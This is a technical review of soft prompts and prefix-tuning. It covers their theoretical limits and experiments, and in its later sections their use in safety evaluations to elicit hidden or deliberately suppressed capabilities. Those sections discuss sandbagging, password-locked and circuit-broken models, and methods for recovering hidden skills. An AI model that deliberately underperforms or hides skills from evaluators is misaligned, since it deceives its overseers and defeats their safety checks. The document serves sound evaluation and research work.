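Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, draw two conclusions from this formula. First, a prompt cannot change the relative attention among the text's own tokens. Suppose that in "the soup was cold", the position of "cold" gives 60% of its attention to "soup", 30% to itself and 5% to each of the other two words. A prompt vector that takes half of the attention reduces these shares to 30%, 15% and 2.5%, so "soup" still gets twice as much as "cold". The ratio of any two text tokens' shares is exp(eᵢⱼ − eᵢₖ), which does not involve the prompt. Full fine-tuning can change this ratio because it changes the matrices that produce the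 queries and keys.

Second, the prompt pushes the output towards vₛ, which is the same for every text. The text affects only how far the output moves, through αᵢ. A longer prompt can push in more directions, up to one for each vector, and the mix of directions can depend on the text. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the mix varied little, since the attention on each prefix position hardly changed between inputs. They suspect that each vector's two roles, attracting attention and setting the direction of the push, conflict.

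### Selecting skills and learning new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested these limits on small transformers that they pretrained themselves. One model, with a single attention layer and a single head, learned to sort ten digits into ascending order. Others learned four tasks at once: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit and adding two to every digit. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so before any tuning the single-layer four-task model was right about a quarter of the time on each.

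| Pretraining | New task | Accuracy with a prefix (%) | Accuracy after training weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort | Descending sort | 0 | 85 (full fine-tuning) |
| Four tasks | One of the four | 90 to 98 | – |
| Four tasks | Ascending sort, then add one | 93 | – |
| Four tasks | Replace each digit with its number of occurrences | 0 to 1 | 92 (LoRA) |

The failure on descending order follows from the formula. The pretrained model attends most to the smallest digits when it writes the first digit of its answer, and a prefix reduces its attention to all the digits by the same factor. The model trained on four tasks already had heads that attended to the smallest digits and heads that attended to the largest, so the prefix only had to push the output towards one of the four answers.

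Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can elicit or combine skills from pretraining but cannot teach a task that needs new attention patterns. The counting task complicates this explanation. LoRA reached 92%, while a prefix of 12 vectors with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%. The researchers applied LoRA only to the MLPs, the small networks in each layer that process every position separately. The matrices that produce the queries and keys stayed frozen in both cases, so freezing them cannot be the whole reason that the prefix failed. LoRA must have changed the vectors reaching later attention layers in a way that the prefix could not, or that training the prefix did not find.

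### Deeper layers

The first layer's output carries the prompt's push into the second layer, where it can change the relative attention among the text's tokens. To see how, Petrov and colleagues leave out everything between the two attention layers. Let μ be the prompt's value vector from the first layer, and let H combine the second layer's query and key matrices, so that two vectors a and b have the score aᵀHb, apart from a constant factor. The second layer's score between positions i and j is then

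αᵢαⱼ μᵀHμ + (1 − αᵢ)αⱼ tᵢᵀHμ + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) μᵀHtⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ.

The last term is the original score, scaled down. If the prompt takes the same share of attention at every position, the first two terms are equal for all j and cancel in the softmax. Of the terms the prompt adds, only the third then raises some tokens' scores relative to others, and it depends on tⱼ but not on tᵢ. A prompt could use this term to make every position attend more to numbers, for example, but not to add a new rule for matching pairs, such as making each closing bracket attend to its own opening bracket. Fine-tuning can add such a rule because it changes H itself.

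A real language model has dozens of layers with MLPs between them, and the effects of a prompt become more complicated with each layer. Petrov and colleagues argue that prompts remain less expressive than fine-tuning in deep models, but their evidence is the counting experiment and the structure of the formulas. They leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models.

The prompt's position also matters, because in a model that attends only to earlier positions, a prompt in front of the text has the same hidden states regardless of the text. SoftCoT and INTACT put their vectors after the question, so from the second layer up, the keys and values at the prompt positions depend on the question. This would be true even of a constant prompt placed there. Petrov and colleagues note that their results may not hold for soft prompts placed after the text. Their results also don't cover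 Input-Tuning, which changes the text's own embeddings and can therefore change relative attention even in the first layer.

### Proofs that prompts can be universal

A later paper seems to contradict these limits. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, with the same weights for every function and only the prefix changed.

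Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, a doctoral thesis that includes both papers, gives the construction in full. The inputs are points on a sphere, and the prefix works as a lookup table. Each prefix vector stores a point pₖ on the sphere together with f(pₖ), the value of the desired function there. For an input x, the head computes

Σₖ exp(λ x·pₖ) f(pₖ) / Σₖ exp(λ x·pₖ).

This is a weighted average of the stored values. A larger λ gives more weight to the points nearest to x. Adding points and raising λ brings the average closer to f(x). The construction needs T + 2 attention layers to approximate functions of a sequence of T inputs.

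Petrov set out to show that prompting is limited and writes that he ended up proving himself wrong, but the two results are compatible. The lookup table depends on how the input attends to the prompt, which the prompt controls freely, and does not need the input's tokens to attend to one another in a new way.

The proof gives little guidance about prompts of practical length. Petrov shows that a number of vectors proportional to ε to the power −(4m² + 14m + 10) is enough for an error of ε on a sphere of dimension m. The smallest case covered is m = 8, where the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the number of vectors by 2³⁷⁸, or about 10¹¹⁴. Much shorter prompts may work, but the proof does not show that they do.

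Most proofs of this kind also rely on weights that the researchers choose to suit the proof:

- *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gave an earlier construction, in which the model has to become deeper as the required precision rises.
- *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) needs fewer prompt tokens, but replaces a standard part of the first layer with a specially designed function.
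- *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that some transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

Whether training on ordinary text produces weights with these properties is unknown, as Petrov acknowledges.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for special weights by proving that a single attention layer with random weights is almost surely enough. Their prompt is again a lookup table with one vector for each stored point, and they find the vectors by solving linear equations that involve the random weights. For functions whose slope is bounded, their error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of vectors and d is the dimension of the input. Halving the bound takes about four times as many vectors when d is 2, and 64 times as many when d is 10.

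A random network has no skills to elicit, so everything specific to the function must come from the prompt. The universality proofs are therefore a poor explanation of why short prompts work on language models, since 10 or 100 vectors could not hold a table of answers to every question a model might receive.

### Limits that hold for any transformer

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) proved in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that, whatever a model's weights, a prompt can make it reproduce only a limited number of input–output pairs when the outputs are arbitrary. Small changes to a prompt have only small effects on the output, so a prompt with p vectors has a limited number of settings that lead to noticeably different behaviour. The logarithm of this number is proportional to p. For k pairs of m tokens each, the logarithm of the number of possible sets of outputs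 is proportional to mk. Once mk exceeds a certain multiple of p, the prompt cannot produce most of them. The number of pairs that a prompt can reliably store therefore grows at most in proportion to p/m.

Meyer and colleagues also prove that every transformer has a ceiling that no prompt can exceed, however long it is. This is consistent with the universality proofs because the ceiling proof assumes fixed precision and a limit on the size of the prompt vectors, whereas Petrov's construction uses larger vectors as the required precision rises. The ceiling depends on how sharply the model's output can change with its input, and the proof doesn't give a practical figure for any particular language model.

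The same researchers calculated that one published universality construction would need a prompt of more than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ numbers to store two input–output pairs at the width of BERT, an older Google model.

Hard prompts are even more limited. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign an output token to each possible input token. A one-token hard prompt can select at most three of them, because there are only three such prompts. Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which one soft vector can select any of the 27. They found a similar but smaller difference in LLaMA-7B. Trying all 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt gave 24,426 different completions, while varying a single soft vector gave 46,812 in a search that was not exhaustive.

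In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to longer hard prompts. They prove that no fixed transformer can solve every task with hard prompts whose length is polynomial in the length of the answers. They also show that hard prompts much longer than the task tend to make the model ignore the question and copy the same answer from the prompt each time. Even deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

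### Prompts as evidence about the task

Attention formulas describe how a prompt acts on a model but do not easily predict which tasks it will help with. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, take a different approach, based on what a model learns in pretraining. Suppose a model trains on sequences from many different tasks without being told which task produced each one. To minimise its loss, it has to infer the task from the sequence so far. An ideal model would predict

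p(next token | sequence) = Σ p(next token | sequence, task) × p(task | sequence),

summed over all the tasks in pretraining.

In this account, a prompt is extra evidence at the start of the sequence that changes the probability of each task. If the target is a single task from pretraining, a long enough prompt can raise that task's probability to almost 1, and the model then predicts as well as if it had trained on that task alone. Genewein and colleagues point out that this can fail when the target is a mixture of tasks, or a new task that requires behaviour unlike anything in pretraining.

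The mixture case is easy to calculate with coin flips. Suppose a model has trained on coins of every possible bias (probability of heads), all equally common. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predicted probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After ten heads in a row, this is 11/12, or about 0.92.

Now suppose the target is a mixture in which half the coins have a bias of 0.2 and half have a bias of 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is the 0.8 kind by four. After ten heads in a row, those odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so the right prediction is almost exactly 0.8. More heads should never raise it above 0.8, since no coin in the mixture has a higher bias.

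A prompt made of real flips can correct this one prediction but makes others worse. The table's last column shows the effect of putting three heads and three tails before each sequence.

| Flips so far | Right prediction for the mixture | Model pretrained on all biases | Same model with three heads and three tails as a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 3 heads | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
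| 8 heads, 2 tails | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The model's prior over the bias is flat. Conditioning on any sequence of flips gives a posterior with a single peak, which narrows as the flips accumulate. Matching the mixture requires two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, which no sequence of flips can produce.

This depends on the pretraining data. If every coin in pretraining had a bias of 1/3 or 2/3, the model's prior would have two peaks, and a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would preserve both. Genewein and colleagues consider such cases rare and somewhat artificial. They may be less rare for language models, because their training text contains many distinct kinds of task rather than an even spread.

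### The coin experiments

A soft prompt is not a sequence of real coin flips, so the theory does not strictly apply to it. Genewein and colleagues therefore tested soft prompts on a small transformer with one attention layer and on an LSTM, an older network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory. They pretrained both on 100-flip sequences from coins of every bias. They then tuned each model, or a prompt for it, on 50-flip sequences from the target and tested it on 200-flip sequences.

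When the target was a single coin of bias 0.2, a soft prompt of six vectors made both networks predict optimally. The researchers also tried every hard prompt of six flips, and none did as well, as the formula would suggest. One head and five tails, for example, give a first prediction of 2/8, or 0.25, and later flips still shift the prediction. Matching the soft prompt's effect would take many more than six real flips. The soft prompt also kept working on sequences longer than those used in tuning, with only minor losses up to 200 flips.

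When the target was the mixture of 0.2 and 0.8, no tuned prompt reached the optimal loss on either network. The soft prompt improved on the untuned model, but lengthening it from six vectors to 25 did not close the remaining gap. Full fine-tuning closed the gap on both networks, and LoRA closed it on the transformer, the only network on which the researchers tried it. Both networks, though small, could therefore learn the task when their weights were changed.

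The experiment supports the theory but does not prove that no soft prompt could work. Training might have missed a better one, and Genewein and colleagues say the limits of prompts made of unnatural vectors are unclear.

The same researchers also trained soft prompts for networks with random weights. With these prompts, the untrained transformer made close to optimal predictions, both for the two-coin mixture and for coins of every bias. Prompts of real flips had little effect on it. Some gap remained on the mixture, consistent with the earlier result. Its predictions also worsened quickly after 50 flips, the length used in tuning, whereas the pretrained transformer with its single-coin prompt had held up well. Soft prompts helped the untrained LSTM very little.

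The difference may arise because attention averages over earlier positions even when its weights are random, and that average already reflects the proportion of heads. An LSTM with random weights has no comparable operation. Whatever the reason, the untrained transformer shows that a soft prompt can make a model perform well without any pretraining.

### Evidence from large models

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, tested how much a constant prompt can do on models with 7 to 35 billion weights. For each pair of published models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, they froze the earlier model and trained a 256-vector prompt on correct answers written by the later one. In 22 of 23 comparisons on mathematics, code and software-agent tasks, the prompt recovered at least 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.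 With the prompt, one model's success rate at fixing real software bugs rose from 24.9% to 45.7%, compared with 44.1% for the version whose weights had changed.

The prompt matched or beat the later model in 15 comparisons, but this probably overstates how well it works, because Zhang and colleagues report the best score among the prompts they evaluated and some of the improvements were small. The highest recovery, 200%, comes from a test of 89 tasks on which reinforcement learning had added only 2.6 points.

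These results are much better than the sorting and counting experiments might suggest. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use its existing skills more reliably, they fit the idea that prompts select skills the model already has. On one mathematics model, the prompt worked mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. It closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' predictions, whereas written instructions to do the same closed at most 2.1%. A model may therefore have useful habits that a soft prompt can bring out but written instructions cannot.

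### What changes when the prompt depends on the input

None of the theoretical results above covers prompt generators, but they suggest what a generator could add.

In the one-layer formula, a generator replaces the fixed value vₛ with one that depends on the input. The prompt still cannot change the relative attention among the text's tokens in that layer, but it can now push the layer's output in a different direction for each text. A powerful generator could also do the task itself. For the model that could not sort in descending order, the generator could sort the digits and encode the result in the prompt. The frozen model would then only have to copy out the result, though it might not be able to.

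In the coin example, suppose each sequence comes with a label, "A" for coins of bias 0.2 and "B" for coins of bias 0.8. A generator could then produce one prompt for A and another for B. Each prompt would have to select only one coin, which soft prompts can do, so the gap on the mixture should disappear.

If the label is instead a random number, the generator cannot do better than the best single prompt, because its average loss is an average of the losses of the prompts it produces. In an intermediate case, the generator reads the first ten flips. It could infer the coin from them and choose the right prompt for the remaining flips, but it would then be making the inference that the frozen model gets wrong.

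But the frozen model also receives the input and may recognise the task without help. Input dependence should therefore matter only when the task can be identified from the input and a constant prompt does not let the model use that information. Zhang and colleagues ran a useful test of this, although they did not design it for that purpose. They trained four prompts for one 4-billion-weight model, each for a different subject, and compared using only the right prompt for each benchmark with putting all four in front of every question.

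| System | Mathematics | Code | Science | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 55.9 | 58.6 | 44.4 | 42.7 | 50.4 |
| The right prompt for each subject | 80.9 | 64.7 | 49.2 | 66.7 | 65.4 |
| All four prompts every time | 80.5 | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 67.8 |

A generator that always picked the right prompt would have scored 65.4, less than the constant combination of all four prompts. The combination has four times as many vectors, and most of its lead comes from science, where the other subjects' prompts evidently helped. But even in mathematics and code, choosing the right prompt gained at most 0.4 points, presumably because the model could tell a mathematics problem from a programming problem by itself.

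INTACT's results were more mixed. Its generator clearly beat a constant prefix in science and commonsense but not in mathematics. The theory would explain this if the constant prefix left the model's approach to science and commonsense questions uncertain, but nobody has tested that explanation.

*All You Need is One* (2025) suggests another reason why constant prompts may adapt poorly. In T5-Base, the prompt positions can attend to the text, but they attended mostly to one another. The paper proposes adding a single input-dependent vector. The attention evidence is indirect, because a prompt influences the text's hidden states when the text positions attend to it, and it can do so strongly even if its own positions don't attend to the text.

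## Measuring a model's capabilities with learned prompts

When a model fails a test, it may lack the skill, or the prompt may not suit the model. Evaluators cannot easily rule out a bad prompt, even after trying many, because nobody can reliably predict which wording will work. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that polite wording raised a model's performance on some questions and lowered it on others.

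Training a soft prompt replaces this guesswork with a search guided by the loss. *Learning How to Ask* (2021), an early example, used soft prompts to get facts out of BERT and similar models. The tuned prompts consistently did much better than the prompts they started from. The researchers also let the mix of prompts depend on the input, but this made little difference because the trained system did not use the input.

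Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines capability elicitation as estimating the score a model would reach after the kind of enhancement a motivated bad actor would carry out, such as fine-tuning, better prompts or more computing time per answer. Further improvement is always possible, so evaluators have no clear point at which to stop. They could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but Google DeepMind considers this probably too cautious and a poor use of safety work. The paper does not specify how much effort is enough.

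### When a failed search is evidence

An evaluator who fails to elicit a dangerous skill from a model needs one argument to conclude that attackers will also fail, and a different one to conclude that the model will not show the skill in ordinary use.

If a hundred full-time specialists cannot get a model to help with a weapon, a lone attacker with the same tools probably can't either. This reasoning no longer holds once a developer publishes the weights, because no team can match everything that outside researchers will discover in later years.

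A model may also do worse in tests than in use, which is called sandbagging when it is deliberate. The usual remedy is to train the model on the dangerous task by adjusting a soft prompt, a LoRA or all the weights. A low score after training is good evidence that the model lacks the skill, but only under certain conditions.

The training tasks have to trigger the same underperformance as the test tasks. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms only at colluding with other AI systems, and that task is among the test tasks, training may not correct the problem.

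Training also has to penalise underperformance. Training on answers written by people can fail to do this, because the model may have better strategies than the ones people demonstrate, and imitating their answers would then limit its score. Reinforcement learning avoids this by rewarding results, but it can only reward strategies that the model tries.

Even with a good training signal, gradient descent might not find the necessary change. If a simple rule makes the model underperform, training on a few examples will probably remove the rule, just as it can remove a model's habit of refusing requests. Skills that a model builds up over a month of work on one task could be much harder to train for. Evaluators can test a method by building models with known hidden skills and checking whether the method recovers them.

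### Conditional distance

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses soft prompts to measure how accessible a behaviour is. The idea is to train prompts of different lengths and find the shortest one that works. Its length is the conditional distance:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }.

Here M is the frozen model, D is the data for the task, L(M, D, n) is the loss after training a prompt of n vectors, and T is the highest loss that counts as success. If one vector is enough, the behaviour is easy to trigger. If it takes many, the behaviour is unlikely to appear by chance, and if no length works, it may be impossible to trigger with any input. Nordby avoids LoRA and prefix tuning for this purpose because they change what happens inside the model and might add a new capability.

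In the simplest experiment, the prompt has to make a model repeat a fixed string indefinitely. The longest string, "the great and terrible meowster jones", is nine tokens. The table shows the losses for the 160-million-parameter model in Pythia, a family of small open models.

| String to repeat | No prompt | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 23.5 | 0.177 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |
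| Five tokens | 17.7 | 3.39 | 1.66 | 0.579 | 0.0087 |
| Nine tokens | 16.3 | 4.04 | 1.92 | 0.370 | 0.004 |

Nordby did not choose a threshold for this task. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the model needs one vector to repeat the one-token string and 16 to repeat the nine-token string. Nordby tested no prompt lengths between 4 and 16, so the true distance for the nine-token string could be anywhere from 5 to 16.

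A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because even an average loss of 0.370 per token corresponds to a probability of only about 69% for each correct token. At that rate, the model would get nine tokens in a row right about 4% of the time. With 64 vectors that chance is about 96%, so an evaluator who wanted reliable repetition would put the distance at 64.

The five-token string shows a more serious problem: at a threshold of 0.5 it needs 64 vectors, which would make it harder to repeat than the nine-token string. Nordby blames unstable training and expects better settings to remove the anomaly. Comparing models of different sizes can also give odd results. With one or four vectors, the 410-million-parameter Pythia had a lower loss on the nine-token string than the 160-million-parameter one, but with 16 vectors its loss was 0.557, just above the threshold. Its distance is therefore 64, four times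 that of the smaller model. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would make the two distances equal.

Poor training can only make a distance look longer than it is, because a better search might find a shorter prompt that works. In a safety test, overestimating the distance is the more dangerous error, because a hidden skill will seem less accessible than it is.

The vectors are also longer in larger models, with 512 numbers each in the smallest Pythia that Nordby used and 1,024 in the largest. Larger models may need fewer vectors partly because each one can hold more information.

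Because most tasks have no obvious threshold, Nordby relies mainly on saturation, the length beyond which extra vectors stop helping. The printed formula for it looks for the first n at which L(M, D, n + 1) − L(M, D, n) ≤ ε, where ε is the smallest improvement that matters. The subtraction is the wrong way round. The loss normally falls as the prompt grows, so this difference is negative and the condition holds immediately, however much the next vector helps. The corrected form is

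S(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε }.

Early saturation can mean either that a behaviour is easy to elicit or that prompts barely elicit it, and the loss is needed to tell which. In another experiment, the prompt had to make the model predict the token eight places ahead instead of the next one. On the largest Pythia, the loss was 7.48 with one vector and 7.10 with 64, so one vector was already close to saturation. But a loss of 7.10 corresponds to a probability below 0.1% for the right token. Nordby suspects that the prompts mostly pushed the models towards common tokens.

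### Ordinary text and chat training

A method that raised every score would be useless for finding hidden skills. Nordby therefore included the task of predicting ordinary text, where no improvement was expected because Pythia's original training had optimised for it. Pythia was trained on the Pile, and RedPajama v2 is a different dataset.

| Model | The Pile, no prompt | The Pile, 64 vectors | RedPajama v2, no prompt | RedPajama v2, 64 vectors |
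|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 3.41 | 3.41 | 3.80 | 3.78 |
| 160 million | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| 410 million | 2.64 | 2.66 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

The prompts did not improve the models' performance on the Pile, so there was no sign that the models were underperforming. Such a sign would have been surprising because, as Nordby points out, it is unclear how a model could keep underperforming at the task its training optimises.

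The prompts made the largest model slightly worse on the Pile at every length. A fully trained prompt should do little or no harm, so these were probably undertrained, as Nordby also suggests. The result makes a large, easily found improvement unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

Nordby also tried to undo chat training with a soft prompt. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, has an original version and one fine-tuned for chat. The chat version was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 2.334 against 2.310 for the original. Training a 64-vector prompt for each version lowered the losses to 2.294 and 2.285, which removed about two-thirds of the difference. The prompted chat model still tended to write dialogue, but it produced questionable content much more readily in its role as an assistant.

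Nordby ran all these experiments, along with some on chess and pathfinding that used input-dependent prompts, on a single graphics card, and stopped before most of the prompts had finished training. Every task used the same learning rate, 0.001, which is very low for prompt tuning. It was evidently high enough for repetition, but it may have limited performance on the harder tasks.

### Separating knowledge from answer format

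Soft prompts have a more immediate use in ordinary benchmarks. A base model, which has been pretrained but not yet instruction-trained, may give the right answer in the wrong format and get no credit. *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German company Aleph Alpha, uses brief prompt tuning to fix this.

In a blog post about the study, Erkan gives an example from GSM8K. Mimi has two dozen seashells, Kyle has twice as many, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's. The base model correctly works out that Leigh has 16. It then repeats the question, gives the answer 8, and starts again without writing the answer in the required format. With a soft prompt, the model does the same calculation, writes 16 after the expected marker and stops.

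Erkan and colleagues train a prompt of ten vectors on a benchmark's own training questions for 80 steps, using about 640 examples. For a model with 7 billion weights, the prompt has about 41,000 trained numbers and training takes about a minute and a half. They keep the prompt and the training short so that the model can learn the format but not much else.

To check this, they score knowledge and format separately. On multiple-choice questions, the knowledge score depends on which option the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what it writes. On open questions, another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the response. The format score does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

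Across seven models and seven datasets, the format score rose to between 90 and 100%, while the knowledge score stayed flat. Multiple-choice formats took about 40 steps to learn and open-ended ones about 80. Soft prompts did much better than plain instructions or three worked examples, and they helped even instruction-tuned models.

The flat knowledge score is good evidence for multiple-choice questions but weaker evidence for open ones, where the untuned model can get credit for several attempts. In the seashell example, the judge would find the correct 16 even though the model went on to write 8. A tuned model that stops after one answer gets only one chance, so its knowledge could improve a little without raising the score.

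The method could also save developers money by predicting which of several base models will be best after instruction training, without training them all. Erkan and colleagues ranked base models by their scores with each type of prompt, then counted how many swaps of adjacent models it took to match the ranking after instruction training. Scores with soft prompts predicted the final ranking more reliably than scores with plain or few-example prompts. Many of the scores without soft prompts were close to zero, so the rankings based on them were largely noise.

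A prompt trained this briefly would also be a useful baseline for generators such as INTACT, because it would show how much of their gain comes from formatting and stopping.

### Password-locked models

Formatting hides a skill by accident, but someone can also hide a skill on purpose. To study deliberate hiding, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the input contains a password (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*).

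They distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a test of translating single words. A hidden capability is one that the model possesses but the evaluator does not know how to elicit.

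For the coding task, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights to give strong solutions when the password appeared before and after a problem, and to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, when the password was absent. They then tried to recover the strong solutions without using the password.

Fine-tuning on four good solutions worked almost as well as fine-tuning on 512 for code, mathematics and explaining errors in code, and a single solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Explaining errors was the only task where fine-tuning on reference answers left a large gap. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter gives the model much less information than a full solution.

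Training on examples from one area of mathematics unlocked the other areas, and some unlocking spread between subjects even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked was not very effective at unlocking the others.

Poor examples were a bigger obstacle. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions from the weaker Llama-7B as examples, the locked model did better than Llama-7B but often remained far below its own performance with the password. An evaluator can therefore underestimate a model if the examples are worse than what the model can produce, however many examples there are.

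Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance on code and on explaining errors. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and rarely reached a correct solution that training could reward.

Real hidden capabilities may be harder to find, because the researchers added the lock after pretraining, and this kind of fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes. In a test on very small models, those locked from the start of training could also be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many examples.

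Greenblatt and colleagues tested fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not soft prompts. Password-locked models would suit soft prompts particularly well, because the password's token embeddings, placed before and after the problem, are already a soft prompt that unlocks the model. The conditional distance is therefore at most the number of password tokens, but it is an open question whether gradient descent can find such a prompt from a few examples. Models with a different password for each subject could also test prompt generators, since a generator could learn to produce a different unlocking prompt for each subject.

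### The Elicitation Game and later sandbagging studies

Hofstätter and colleagues used a method called circuit-breaking to make hidden skills harder to recover. The method starts with a password-locked model and trains both its hidden states and its answers to differ when the password is absent. The researchers compared fine-tuning with techniques based on prompting and on activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states directly while it runs, typically by adding a fixed vector.

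On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from both kinds of locked model, but steering failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when an evaluator has enough access. Combining techniques also seemed to help.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that steering failed because adding a vector is the wrong operation. They compare a model's hidden states when it answers honestly and when it underperforms, and take the average difference as a direction v of length one. They then replace each hidden state h with

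h − (hᵀv)v + t\*v.

The first two terms remove h's component along v, and the last term replaces it with t\*, the average value from honest answers. In a locked Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average value along v was −28 without the password and 68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way between them, to roughly 31, and then rose steeply. Setting the value to zero recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy because zero is below that threshold. Adding a vector can also fail if it is too small to move the value past the threshold.

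On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the method recovered 94 to 101% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions, about the same as fine-tuning. It also recovered 99% and 94% on two Mistral models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, but only 44% on their Gemma-2-9B model. On coding tasks, it worked well for three specialised coding models and poorly for a general one. It failed on circuit-broken models, where later layers undid the change.

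These results do not yet give evaluators a way to unlock an unfamiliar model. For the password-locked models, the honest hidden states came from running the model with the password, and anyone who has the password can already unlock the model. Two to five pairs of honest and dishonest answers were enough to find the direction, so an evaluator who could get a few honest answers without the password might be able to find it too. The direction also depended on how the researchers produced the sandbagging. A direction found with school science questions unlocked hazardous knowledge in the same kind of locked model, but a direction from a model told to underperform did not work on a password-locked one.

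Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) avoid using the password in another study, *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They group attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within each layer, by whether their outputs vary together across questions. They then find the heads that lose the most connections to their group when the model underperforms. For locked models, they get a stand-in for honest behaviour by starting the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to the correct answer.

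When a Mistral-24B had been told to underperform, switching off the selected heads raised its accuracy from 24% to 53%, while switching off random heads did not help. The researchers then trained a small replacement for each selected head's output and compared the result with other techniques. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The models in the first two columns were prompted to underperform, and those in the other two are of the kind Hofstätter and colleagues built.

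| Technique | Mistral-24B, told to underperform | Qwen3-32B, told to underperform | Mistral Instruct, password-locked | Mistral Instruct, circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's reply | 30.8 | 67.8 | 50.3 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 15.6 | 73.0 | 51.4 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 33.0 | 56.5 | 15.5 | 0.1 |
| LoRA | 64.9 | 57.1 | 21.5 | 34.0 |
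| Full fine-tuning | 68.1 | 63.6 | 17.8 | 29.4 |
| Trained replacements for selected heads | 71.4 | 70.3 | 51.6 | 39.2 |

A technique that works on one model can fail badly on another. Five worked examples were the best of these techniques on Qwen, but on Mistral-24B they gave lower accuracy than the 24% the model scored with no help. An evaluator who had tried only worked examples would have concluded that Mistral-24B had almost none of the knowledge being tested.

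Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the password-locked model, where simple prompts scored more than twice as high. This seems to conflict with Hofstätter and colleagues' advice to prefer fine-tuning. Fine-tuning probably did badly because it had too few examples. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main comparison, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred to unlock multiple-choice answers. Fine-tuning on so few examples was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs of full fine-tuning on Qwen.

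Neither Le and colleagues nor Niyigaba and colleagues included soft prompts in their comparisons. A soft prompt could plausibly do what grafting does, since both move hidden states in particular directions, and training would increase the shift until the answers improved. It might fail on circuit-broken models for the same reason grafting does. However, the password still unlocks those models, so at least one input gets past the circuit-breaking.

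### Could a soft prompt miss a planted behaviour?

Nordby argues that a model's skills are hard to hide from a soft prompt. The search for a soft prompt follows gradients through all of the model's layers, as the original training did. This makes the search far more powerful than trying prompts by hand, but it can still fail because it changes only a few input vectors, while the original training could change every weight. For instance, Petrov and colleagues' small transformer learned to count digits through LoRA but not through a prefix.

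Nordby's own post about the paper, *Soft prompts for evaluation*, acknowledges that a failed search does not prove the skill is absent. A serious search would tune the training settings and train many prompts, because the result can depend on where training starts.

The post also proposes a contest between LoRA and large groups of soft prompts. One team would use LoRA to make a model show a behaviour only in response to certain inputs. Another team, without knowing those inputs, would train soft prompts to elicit the behaviour. If the first team could plant a behaviour that no soft prompt elicited, a failed search would be weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. If the soft prompts kept eliciting the planted behaviours, evaluators could put more trust in a failed search.

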